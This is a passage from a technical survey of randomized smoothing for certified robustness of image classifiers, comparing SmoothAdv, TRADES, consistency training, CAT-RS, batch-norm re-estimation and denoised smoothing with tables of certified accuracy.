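SmoothAdv also benefits from having hundreds of models to choose from at each radius, while the Gaussian row has four. But it still certifies more images when Salman and colleagues compare one representative model per noise level. Its best certified accuracies even exceed the Gaussian-trained models' empirical accuracy under attack.

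SmoothAdv also reduces abstentions, because the network more often gives one class a clear majority of the votes. At r = 2.0, where only models with σ = 1.0 can certify anything, the best Gaussian-trained model abstains on 29.5% of images and the best SmoothAdv model on 13.2%.

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at r = 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at r = 2.0, measured on 500 images. More training data mostly helped at small radii. On CIFAR-10, pre-training on downsampled ImageNet and adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at r = 0.25, but certified accuracy at r = 1.0 never exceeded 40%, however the extra data was used.

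These were the best results of 2019, but other approaches have since done better in some settings. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that SmoothAdv slows the loss of certified accuracy at larger radii, but that accuracy falls much less with methods that first remove the noise using a diffusion model.

### The size of the training attack

The radii at which certified accuracy improves depend on the attack size ε. The SmoothAdv rows below use DDN with two steps, one noise vector and σ = 0.5.

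| Training at σ = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.25 | 64% | 46% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.5 | 63% | 47% | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 57% | 46% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 47% | 41% | 35% | 26% | 23% |

Compared with Gaussian training, adversarial training with a small attack (ε = 0.5) lowers accuracy at r = 0 by only two points and raises certified accuracy at r = 1.0 by seven. Training with a larger attack (ε = 2.0) lowers accuracy at r = 0 by 18 points and raises certified accuracy at r = 1.75 by 18. The best ε therefore depends on the target radius, as the best σ does.

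Small differences in these tables mean little, because the tables' figures for Gaussian training differ by up to two percentage points from those Cohen and colleagues reported. With PGD and the same two steps and single noise vector, certified accuracy at r = 1.0 stayed between 25% and 28% as ε varied.

### What the search costs

Gaussian training processes one noisy copy of each image per update. SmoothAdv processes m noisy copies in each of T attack steps and m more in the update itself, for a total of (T + 1)m. The total is 3 in the smallest setting, which uses two steps and one noise vector, and 88 with ten steps and eight noise vectors. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues took between a few hours and a few days to train one model on a single graphics card.

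Finding good settings takes even more compute. The CIFAR-10 search covered four noise levels, four attack sizes, four values of m, five values of T and two attacks, giving 640 possible combinations, or 160 per noise level. At one day per model, trying all 160 would take one GPU more than five months.

In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) cite this heavy tuning for each σ as a drawback of SmoothAdv. Their method, AdvMacer, trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly and with a large certified radius. They report a higher average certified radius than SmoothAdv with the same amount of computation, but that metric favors easy images, so the improvement may not hold at every radius.

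A much smaller search would probably capture most of the gain. The choice of attack mattered more than the number of steps. With one noise vector, going from two steps to six raised the best certified accuracy at r = 1.0 only from 28% to 30% with PGD and left it at 35% with DDN.

### TRADES with smoothing noise

A different form of adversarial training gives similar results when it includes the noise. TRADES, which won a 2018 competition for defenses against adversarial attacks, penalizes a network for changing its output under attack. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, added Gaussian noise to it. Their method minimizes the average over images and noise of

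ℓ(f(x + η), y) + β max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + η), f(x′ + η)).

Here f stands for the network's full output, not just its chosen class. The left-hand term is the Gaussian training loss. The right-hand term penalizes the largest difference an attacker can cause between two outputs under the same noise, and β sets the penalty's strength.

Blum and colleagues measured certified accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255. Gaussian smoothing certifies only ℓ2 distances, so they had to convert this limit to an ℓ2 radius. A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by at most t has an ℓ2 length of at most t√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers every permitted perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the radius is 2/255 × √3,072, or about 0.435.

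A classifier trained using TRADES with ε = 0.435, σ = 0.12, β = 6 and ten attack steps certified 62.6% of the test images, compared with 60.8% for the best SmoothAdv model trained without extra data. The other certified defenses in the comparison reached at most 54.0%. The TRADES classifier was less accurate on unattacked images, at 78.8% compared with SmoothAdv's 82.1%, so TRADES is not a clear improvement.

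The SmoothAdv model uses σ = 0.12, and at that noise level a radius of 0.435 is close to the cap of 0.46. An image therefore counts as certified at this radius only if f misclassifies at most three of its 100,000 noisy copies.

Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is close to the best that smoothing can achieve, even though the ℓ2 ball also contains many perturbations that the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Blum and colleagues prove that if a noise distribution guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to the number of dimensions for nearly all pixels.

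Larger ℓ∞ limits are hard to certify. Certifying the common limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best SmoothAdv model certifies 24% of images at a radius of 1.75. On ImageNet, even a limit of 1/255 requires a radius of about 1.5, at which Salman and colleagues certify 38.2% of images, compared with 28.6% for Gaussian training.

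## Training for consistent predictions under noise

Consistency training raises certified accuracy about as much as SmoothAdv does without attacking the network during training. It gives the network two noisy copies of each image and adds a penalty when the predictions differ. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.0% to 37.8%. The best SmoothAdv model reaches 37.2% and takes more than twice as long to train.

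### Two ways to fail at a radius

An image fails at a target radius r if g misclassifies it, or if g classifies it correctly with too small a radius. Jeong and Shin therefore split the share of failing images into two parts:

P(g(x) ≠ y) + P(g(x) = y and R < r).

The first part is called natural error and the second robust error. In the earlier example of six images, with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the cat is a natural error because g labels it "dog". The horse, frog and deer are robust errors because g labels them correctly but their radii are too small. The ship and the truck are neither kind of error.

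Training on noisy images reduces natural error. Robust error is harder to reduce because it depends on the votes for g, which give gradient descent no direction to follow. Jeong and Shin get around this with an upper bound:

P(g(x) = y and R < r) ≤ P(p_A < Φ(r/σ)).

The right-hand side counts every image whose top class gets too few votes, whether or not that class is correct. If the network outputs the same probabilities for every noisy copy of an image, f always returns the same class, so p_A is 1 and the image has no robust error at any radius. The probabilities can also vary without causing robust error, as long as the top class stays the same.

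Consistency alone does not reduce natural error. A network that always predicts "cat" has no robust error, but it misclassifies 90% of CIFAR-10. The consistency penalty must therefore be combined with a loss that uses the correct labels.

### The loss

Let F(x) be the network's list of class probabilities, η₁ to η_m the noise vectors drawn for an image, and F̂(x) the average of the m noisy predictions. The loss for that image is

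(1/m) Σ [ℓ(F(x + ηᵢ), y) + λ ℓ(F(x + ηᵢ), F̂(x))],

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. The left-hand term is the ordinary Gaussian training loss. The right-hand term is the consistency penalty, which compares each noisy prediction with the average of them all, and λ sets its strength. Jeong and Shin normally use m = 2.

The penalty is the sum of two quantities. The first is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the mean prediction and the individual predictions, which is zero when all the predictions match. The second is the entropy of the mean prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability.

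A two-class example shows what the penalty adds. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on one noisy copy and 0.40 on the other, while network B gives it 0.616 on both.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct votes | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gaussian training loss | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Disagreement | 0.27 | 0 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.90 | 0.67 |
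| Total loss at λ = 20 | 18.4 | 13.8 |

Networks A and B have the same Gaussian training loss, even though B gets both votes right and A gets only one right. With the penalty, B's loss is clearly lower than A's.

If network B gave the correct class a probability of 0.616 on every noisy copy, all 100,000 votes would be correct and CERTIFY would return the largest possible radius, 1.91 at σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv and MACER train on the average probability as a stand-in for the vote share, and a vote share of 0.616 would give a radius of only 0.15. Jeong and Shin argue that this approximation pushes networks toward higher confidence than the certificate requires.

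Their own penalty also favors confidence to some extent, since uncertainty still gives network B a penalty of 0.67. But across 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST test image, their network's confidence was lower and varied less than that of networks trained by the other methods.

The paper's preprint uses the loss above. In the conference version, Jeong and Shin multiply only the disagreement by λ and give the entropy a separate weight, usually 0.5. The figures below come from the preprint unless stated otherwise.

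### All the base models at σ = 0.5

The table compares CIFAR-10 models smoothed at σ = 0.5. The standard adversarially trained networks come from *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, with their normalization layers unadjusted. "Best ACR" marks the released SmoothAdv model with the highest average certified radius at this σ, chosen from the hundreds that Salman and colleagues trained.

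| Training method | Network | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 13.8% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 0.154 |
| Standard adversarial, ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 0.367 |
| Gaussian | ResNet-18 | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% | 0.494 |
| Gaussian | ResNet-110 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
| Stability training | ResNet-110 | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 0.521 |
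| MACER | ResNet-110 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 0.691 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed settings | ResNet-110 | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% | 0.689 |
| SmoothAdv, best ACR | ResNet-110 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | ResNet-110 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | ResNet-110 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |

One set of models uses a pre-activation ResNet-18 and the other uses a ResNet-110. The difference in architecture can't explain the large gaps, because the two Gaussian-trained models differ by less than four points at every radius shown, while the ℓ∞ network is about 40 points below the consistency-trained ones at r = 0.5.

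Compared with Gaussian training, consistency training with λ = 20 raises certified accuracy at r = 1.0 by 15.8 points but lowers accuracy at r = 0 by 6.7 points. With λ = 10, it gains 14.4 points at r = 1.0 and loses less than one point at r = 0. λ = 10 is therefore the better choice unless certified accuracy at large radii matters most.

The λ = 10 model also certifies more images than SmoothAdv with fixed settings at every radius Jeong and Shin report, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Of the two models with the highest ACR, the λ = 20 model certifies more images than the best SmoothAdv model up to r = 1.0 and fewer from r = 1.25.

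On one graphics card, Gaussian training took 4.6 hours, consistency training took 8.7, MACER took 14.1 and SmoothAdv took 23.1. Consistency training takes about twice as long as Gaussian training because it processes two noisy copies of each image instead of one.

Each row is from a single training run. Jeong and Shin repeated training only on MNIST, where the standard deviation of the ACR over five runs was below 0.003 for both consistency training and SmoothAdv. If CIFAR-10 results vary as little, random initialization does not explain the gap between 0.737 and 0.717.

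*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* reprints a row for consistency training at σ = 0.5 that the table above leaves out. The row lists a certified accuracy of 52.3% at r = 0 and an ACR of 0.726. These figures match a different model in the conference version of Jeong and Shin's paper, one trained with SmoothAdv plus a consistency penalty. In that version, their model trained with the penalty but without adversarial training certifies 64.3% at r = 0, so the reprinted row understates the accuracy of consistency training at that radius by 12 points.

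### Separating the noise from the penalty

Unlike standard adversarial training, consistency training adds Gaussian noise to the training images and penalizes disagreement between predictions under that noise. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of either one. The rows for Gaussian training, which uses the noise without the penalty, help separate the effects of the noise and the penalty.

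At r = 0.5, the Gaussian-trained ResNet-18 certifies 40.4% of images, and the ℓ∞ adversarially trained one certifies 10.5%. Adding the λ = 20 penalty to Gaussian training on the ResNet-110 raises certified accuracy by only 5.9 points. Most of the gain at this radius therefore comes from replacing adversarial training with training on noise.

At r = 1.0, the consistency penalty can matter more than training with noise. The Gaussian-trained ResNet-18 has a certified accuracy of 20.8%, only slightly above the 18.4% of the ℓ2 adversarially trained network, while the penalty adds 15.8 points on the ResNet-110. The consistency-trained models here have much higher certified accuracy than the adversarially trained ones, but how much of the difference comes from the penalty depends on the radius and on the adversarially trained network used for comparison.

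### Why stability training does not help

Stability training, a method from Li and colleagues, also penalizes inconsistent predictions but certifies no more than Gaussian training overall. It minimizes

ℓ(F(x), y) + λ ℓ(F(x), F(x + η)).

The network learns the correct label only from the clean image, and the penalty makes its predictions for the clean and noisy images more similar. In consistency training, the network learns the label from the noisy images, and the clean image is not used.

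Jeong and Shin tried five values of λ at each noise level and reported the best result. Stability training reached an ACR of 0.421 at σ = 0.25, 0.521 at σ = 0.5 and 0.526 at σ = 1.0, slightly below Gaussian training each time. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the need to perform well on both clean and noisy images, which is harder than performing well on noisy images alone. Accuracy on the clean image also helps little with certification, since the votes for g come from noisy copies.

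Stability training also fails at much lower penalty strengths than consistency training, which still worked well at λ = 20. With λ = 5, 10 or 20, stability training gave a certified accuracy between 10.0% and 10.8% at every radius below the cap, which is what a network would achieve by giving nearly every image the same label.

### Where SmoothAdv keeps its lead

SmoothAdv does slightly better than consistency training on ImageNet. Jeong and Shin used λ = 10 for both noise levels and tested on 500 images.

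| Training on ImageNet | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0 | 0 | 0.733 |
| Consistency, σ = 0.5 | 54% | 48% | 41% | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0.809 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 | 54% | 49% | 43% | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0.825 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 0.875 |
| Consistency, σ = 1.0 | 41% | 37% | 34% | 30% | 25% | 18% | 1.008 |
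| SmoothAdv, σ = 1.0 | 40% | 37% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 1.040 |

SmoothAdv leads by at most two percentage points, or about ten images, at the radii shown. Consistency training may also lose its speed advantage on ImageNet. The SmoothAdv models there used a single attack step and one noise vector, so training processed each image about twice per update, the same as consistency training with m = 2.

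On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the best SmoothAdv model has an ACR of 0.785, against 0.742 for consistency training with λ = 20. The SmoothAdv model also certifies more images at every radius reported. Consistency training with λ = 10 has higher accuracy than the SmoothAdv model at r = 0 (47.1% against 45.6%) but lower accuracy from r = 0.75 onward.

Jeong and Shin also added the penalty to the best SmoothAdv settings. This raised ACR from 0.785 to 0.799 at σ = 1.0 but made almost no difference at σ = 0.5. In the conference version, the combination reached 0.816 at σ = 1.0, but accuracy at r = 0 fell from 45.6% to 41.7%. Part of that higher ACR therefore came from giving up accuracy at small radii.

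### The best noise level shifts

At a given radius, consistency-trained models often reach their highest certified accuracy at a lower noise level than Gaussian-trained models do. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with λ = 20 for the consistency-trained models.

| Radius | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | Consistency, σ = 0.25 | Consistency, σ = 0.5 | Consistency, σ = 1.0 |
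|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.2% | 54.9% | 39.2% | 67.5% | 53.9% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 42.8% | 34.0% | 57.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 27.8% | 46.9% | 43.4% | 32.3% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 22.0% | 21.6% | 0 | 37.8% | 28.4% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 8.3% | 14.0% | 0 | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| 1.75 | 0 | 3.9% | 11.8% | 0 | 21.0% | 18.9% |

The best σ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at r = 0.75, and from 1.0 to 0.5 at r = 1.5 and r = 1.75.

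At σ = 0.25, consistency training nearly doubles the number of images certified at r = 0.75, where almost every vote must be correct, but adds only six percentage points at r = 0.25. The consistency penalty thus mainly turns large majorities into nearly unanimous votes, which helps more images meet the stricter vote requirement at a low σ.

Comparing training methods at one shared σ can understate or overstate the difference between them. At σ = 0.5, consistency training leads Gaussian training by 10.9 points at r = 0.75 and by 18.7 points at r = 1.5. When each method uses its own best σ, the lead is 14.4 points at r = 0.75 and 13.0 points at r = 1.5.

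### Penalty strength, sample count and loss form

Jeong and Shin ran most of their ablations (experiments that vary one part of the method at a time) on MNIST. Certified accuracy at σ = 1.0 changed with λ as follows.

| λ | r = 0 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gaussian) | 96.4% | 79.9% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 1.620 |
| 1 | 96.0% | 81.0% | 38.7% | 15.5% | 1.707 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 20.6% | 1.741 |
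| 20 | 92.5% | 76.3% | 44.2% | 26.8% | 1.750 |
| 35 | 81.6% | 66.7% | 45.3% | 31.4% | 1.654 |
| 40 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 0.432 |

Most of the gain in ACR comes at λ = 1, where accuracy at r = 0 falls by only 0.4 points. Larger values mainly raise accuracy at large radii and lower it at small ones. The network collapses between λ = 35 and λ = 40. At λ = 40 it apparently labels every image "1", since its accuracy matches that digit's share of the MNIST test set, about 11.3%.

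The two-class example suggests why. Suppose a third network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 on both noisy copies. Its Gaussian training loss is high, at 4.6, but its penalty is 0.056 because the two predictions agree and are nearly certain. At λ = 20 its total loss is 5.7, less than half of network B's 13.8, although B classifies both copies correctly. Once λ exceeds about 7, the third network's confident errors have a lower total loss than B's hesitant correct answers. Across a whole dataset, the easiest way to lower the loss under a strong enough penalty can therefore be to give the same confident answer to every image.

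Jeong and Shin regard the collapse as desirable because it lets λ control the whole range from accuracy to robustness. In practice, accuracy drops abruptly once λ is too large, and the safe limit depends on the details. In their supplement, accuracy at r = 0 with the conference version's penalty is 93.0% at λ = 20, 73.2% at λ = 25 and 44.9% at λ = 30. It is therefore safer to check accuracy at r = 0 on held-out images before increasing λ.

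The number of noise samples, m, matters much less. Raising m from 2 to 8 increased ACR from 1.750 to 1.771 at σ = 1.0 and made almost no difference at lower noise levels. At least two samples are necessary, because a single prediction always equals its own average.

Other measures of disagreement also work. At λ = 20 and σ = 1.0, ACR was 1.677 with the squared difference between two predictions, 1.713 with the KL divergence alone and 1.750 with the full cross-entropy (the KL divergence plus an entropy term). At λ = 5, the supplement reports 1.732 for the squared difference, 1.729 for the KL divergence and 1.740 for the conference version's own penalty. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly when the penalty is strong. Jeong and Shin found that without the entropy term, a strong penalty often pushed predictions toward equal probabilities for every class, which makes them consistent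 but uninformative about the image.

The settings also carry over to other networks. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, consistency training with λ = 20 reached an ACR of 0.699 with a 20-layer residual network and 0.679 with a 40-layer DenseNet. SmoothAdv with fixed settings reached 0.692 and 0.671. The SmoothAdv settings that worked best for the ResNet-110 gave lower ACRs on both smaller networks, at 0.682 and 0.659. But in the conference version, where consistency training uses λ = 10, SmoothAdv has the higher ACR on both, so the ranking on small networks depends on λ.

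### Confidence-aware training

Consistency training applies the same penalty to every image, including images that the network can't classify reliably under noise. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) introduces CAT-RS, which instead adjusts the loss to each image. CAT-RS draws four noisy copies of the image and estimates the network's confidence as the share it classifies correctly.

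The method then draws a number K from a binomial distribution with four trials, where the success probability is the share of an image's four noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. It trains only on the K copies with the lowest loss, but always keeps at least one so that images the network has not yet learned still contribute. K is always 4 if the network gets all four copies right, and equals 4 about 32% of the time if it gets three right.

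When K is 4, CAT-RS adds a second loss. An attack alters each noise vector slightly to move the network's prediction as far as possible from a fixed target, and the network trains on the worst result. The target is the average prediction under noise of a separate network already trained with Gaussian noise. This extends consistency from randomly drawn noise to the most harmful noise nearby, but only for images that the network already classifies well.

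At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, CAT-RS has 2.3 points higher certified accuracy at r = 1.0 than the conference version of consistency training, but two points lower at r = 0. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, it improves on consistency training at every radius reported and matches Gaussian training's 44% at r = 0. Because of the attack, CAT-RS takes about as much compute to train as SmoothAdv, so it lacks the main practical advantage of consistency training.

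Jeong and colleagues also tested the smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at σ = 0.25. Consistency training raised average accuracy at r = 0 only slightly over Gaussian training, from 64.4% to 65.6%, while CAT-RS reached 70.1%.

The simpler penalty is still used because it takes little compute. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues used consistency training for a network that chooses a noise level for each image, because it was the fastest method with competitive results.

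### Consistent representations

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) uses "consistency" in a partly different sense. Its method first trains a network without class labels and then fine-tunes it with Jeong and Shin's loss.

The first stage builds on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. The network receives two copies of an image with the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths. Training makes its internal representations of the two copies similar to each other and different from those of other images. Over many steps, this links very noisy images to nearly clean ones. An additional loss on altered versions of clean images helps prevent the network from learning trivial representations.

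Jeong and Shin train for agreement between class predictions under independent noise vectors of the same strength. This first stage instead trains for agreement between internal representations under different strengths of the same noise pattern. The second stage uses Jeong and Shin's form of consistency, with separate fine-tuning for each σ.

The two stages appear to depend on each other. Lei and colleagues found it hard to train a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, from scratch with the fine-tuning loss, but training converged smoothly after the first stage. They suspect that an untrained network has difficulty learning useful features and consistent predictions at the same time.

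Their table for ImageNet gives the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | 55% | 50% | 44% | 34% | 24% |
| SmoothAdv | 67% | 56% | 43% | 37% | 27% |
| Lei and colleagues, base model | 76.8% | 63.0% | 45.6% | 34.8% | 28.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper model | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

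The gap at small radii overstates the weakness of consistency training, because Jeong and Shin did not train an ImageNet model at σ = 0.25, the noise level that works best at those radii. The newer models also use a different architecture and an extra training stage, so it is unclear from the table how much of the improvement comes from consistent representations. The deeper model's lead of more than seven points over consistency training at r = 1.0 is still substantial.

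On CIFAR-10 the advantage is smaller. The new model certifies 61.4% of images at r = 0.5 and 39.2% at r = 1.0, compared with 58.1% and 37.8% in the row for consistency training. The 37.8% matches the conference version's result for SmoothAdv combined with consistency training, whereas the model trained without attacks certifies 36.2%. Lei and colleagues tested their model on only 500 images, so its lead at either radius is within sampling error.

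## Preparing an existing model for the noise

Updating only the averages stored in the normalization layers of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network can raise the share of images it certifies at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5 from 10.5% to 43.9%. The update takes one pass over a batch of noisy images and doesn't change the network's weights. Another approach keeps the whole network as it is and puts a denoiser in front of it.

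### What batch normalization stores

Batch normalization keeps the values inside a network on a standard scale. During training, each normalization layer computes the mean and variance of every channel (the output of one learned filter) over the current batch of images. It then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each channel mean 0 and variance 1. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances. After training, the network uses these averages for every image, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

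The stored averages don't fit noisy images. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1 on the training images and the smoothing noise adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation becomes √5, or about 2.24, but the layer still divides by 1, so the next layer receives values more than twice as spread out as those it was trained on. The means also shift, because most networks replace negative values with zero, so extra spread raises the average.

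Nandy, Saha and colleagues, in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, correct this with a method they call certification through adaptation:

1. Add noise at the smoothing σ to a batch of clean images.
2. Run a copy of the network on the batch and replace its stored means and variances with those of the noisy images.
3. Freeze the copy and use it as the base classifier in CERTIFY.

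This re-estimation uses no gradient steps or labels, and images from the training set or the test set give almost the same results. Researchers had already used this kind of method for problems such as blur and fog, where it requires many examples of an unknown distortion. With smoothing, the defender adds the noise and so can generate as many examples as needed.

Freezing the copy matters because the proof assumes that the same f classifies noisy versions of both the original and the attacked image. If the statistics came from a batch containing the attacked image, the attacker could change f. The published pseudocode re-estimates the statistics for each test image, so f can vary slightly between images. Estimating them once per noise level and storing the result avoids this.

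### Noisy accuracy after re-estimation

The table shows accuracy on single noisy images after re-estimation.

| Network | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 31.0% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ bound 4/255 | 53.4% | 44.9% | 33.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 bound 3.0 | 53.7% | 47.3% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 40.1% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ bound 8/255 | 74.2% | 62.4% | 51.0% |
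| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 bound 1.0 | 75.8% | 64.9% | 53.5% |

At σ = 0.5, both adversarially trained ImageNet networks had accuracy below 1% before the correction, so the outdated statistics caused most of their failure. The correction helps the ordinary networks much less. A network therefore needs both correct statistics and learned features that survive strong noise, which adversarial training evidently produces.

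The ImageNet network trained with the ℓ2 bound still loses some accuracy under noise, classifying 59.8% of clean images correctly but only 47.3% of noisy ones at σ = 0.5. This loss could come from the weights or from the noise hiding information in the image.

On ImageNet, the correction has to be nearly complete. A blend of 10% new and 90% old statistics gives the ℓ∞ network only 2.1% accuracy, while an even blend gives 41.1%. Accuracy there also rises with batch size, from 11.5% with eight images to 41.4% with 64 and 44.8% with 512. On CIFAR-10, eight images are enough for 57.2%.

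Nandy and colleagues tested only residual networks with batch normalization. Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes its statistics afresh from each input and stores none, so outdated averages can't cause such a network to fail under noise, and there are none to re-estimate. The experiments therefore don't show whether an adversarially trained transformer would fail at σ = 0.5 or, if it did, whether it could be corrected with as little computation.

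### Certified accuracy after re-estimation

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. All the networks are ResNet-18s from the same paper, and only the adversarially trained ones have re-estimated statistics.

| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial, 8/255 | 64.2% | 42.9% | 22.7% | 7.9% | 0.520 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, 12/255 | 59.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 14.5% | 0.583 |
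| ℓ2 adversarial, 1.0 | 66.1% | 46.2% | 26.9% | 11.4% | 0.582 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, 1.5 | 63.7% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 20.2% | 0.687 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, 3.0 | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.8% | 0.721 |
| Gaussian | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% | 0.494 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 64.0% | 49.5% | 34.6% | 21.2% | 0.694 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 57.6% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 27.5% | 0.733 |

All five adversarially trained networks in the table certify more images at r = 0.5 than the Gaussian-trained one. The network trained with an ℓ2 bound of 1.5 has certified accuracy within one percentage point of SmoothAdv with ε = 1.0 at every radius shown, although it was trained without Gaussian noise. At r = 1.0, the network trained with a bound of 3.0 comes close to the 37.8% that Jeong and Shin's consistency training reached on a larger network.

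Networks trained with the smallest perturbation bounds, 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, certify 31.8% and 33.8% of images at r = 0.5, less than the Gaussian-trained network. As the ℓ∞ bound increases from 4/255 to 16/255, certified accuracy at r = 1.0 rises from 10.0% to 30.6%. This trend did not appear before re-estimation, probably because the wrong statistics hid it. Networks trained without early stopping certify fewer images, especially at large radii.

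Nandy and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to decide when to stop adversarial training, and those images also count toward certified accuracy. This favors the adversarially trained networks, but the images make up only a tenth of the test set, so the bias is probably small.

On ImageNet, the correction doesn't fully replace training with noise. The ℓ2 network certifies 50.2% of images at r = 0 and 43.0% at r = 0.5, compared with 68.2% and 54.4% for the Gaussian-trained network. At r = 1.5 the ℓ2 network certifies slightly more, 30.8% against 28.6%, but the difference is 11 of the 500 images.

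### Predicting with one model and certifying another

Nandy and colleagues claim that their method provides certificates without reducing the original network's clean accuracy or its resistance to attack. To do this, the system returns the class that the original network f predicts for the image without noise, then certifies a second classifier, g, which is the smoothed version of the adapted copy.

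When f and g disagree, the certificate applies to a class that the system does not return. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with an ℓ2 bound of 1.0 classifies 81.6% of clean images correctly, but CERTIFY returns the correct class for only 66.1%. So for at least 15.5% of images, the system gives a correct answer with no matching certificate.

Even if f and g agree on the original image, the certificate proves only that g keeps its answer under every perturbation shorter than R. An attacker has to fool f to change the system's output, and the evidence that f resists such an attack is still only empirical.

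There are two simple ways to make the guarantee cover the output. The system could return g's answer, but its accuracy would then be closer to 66% than to 82%. Or it could answer only when f and g agree. Apart from CERTIFY's small error rate, g's class cannot change within the certified radius, so the system could only return that class or abstain. An attacker could still force it to abstain by fooling f. The certified accuracies in the table are valid for g, but they and f's clean accuracy do not describe a single certified classifier.

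### Removing the noise before classification

Denoised smoothing works with any kind of network, including one that its user can reach only through an online service. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, place a denoiser D in front of an existing classifier and smooth the combination:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(D(x + η)) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The theorem treats D followed by f as a single base classifier. Salman and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers this combination and not the original classifier.

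Earlier defenses used denoisers to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them. In randomized smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If it does this badly, certified radii shrink, but the certificates stay valid.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, using one of two objectives. One minimizes the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. The other, the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same class it gave the clean one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier whose internals were available, training with the stability objective led to more certified images, presumably because a small squared error can still include changes that mislead the classifier.

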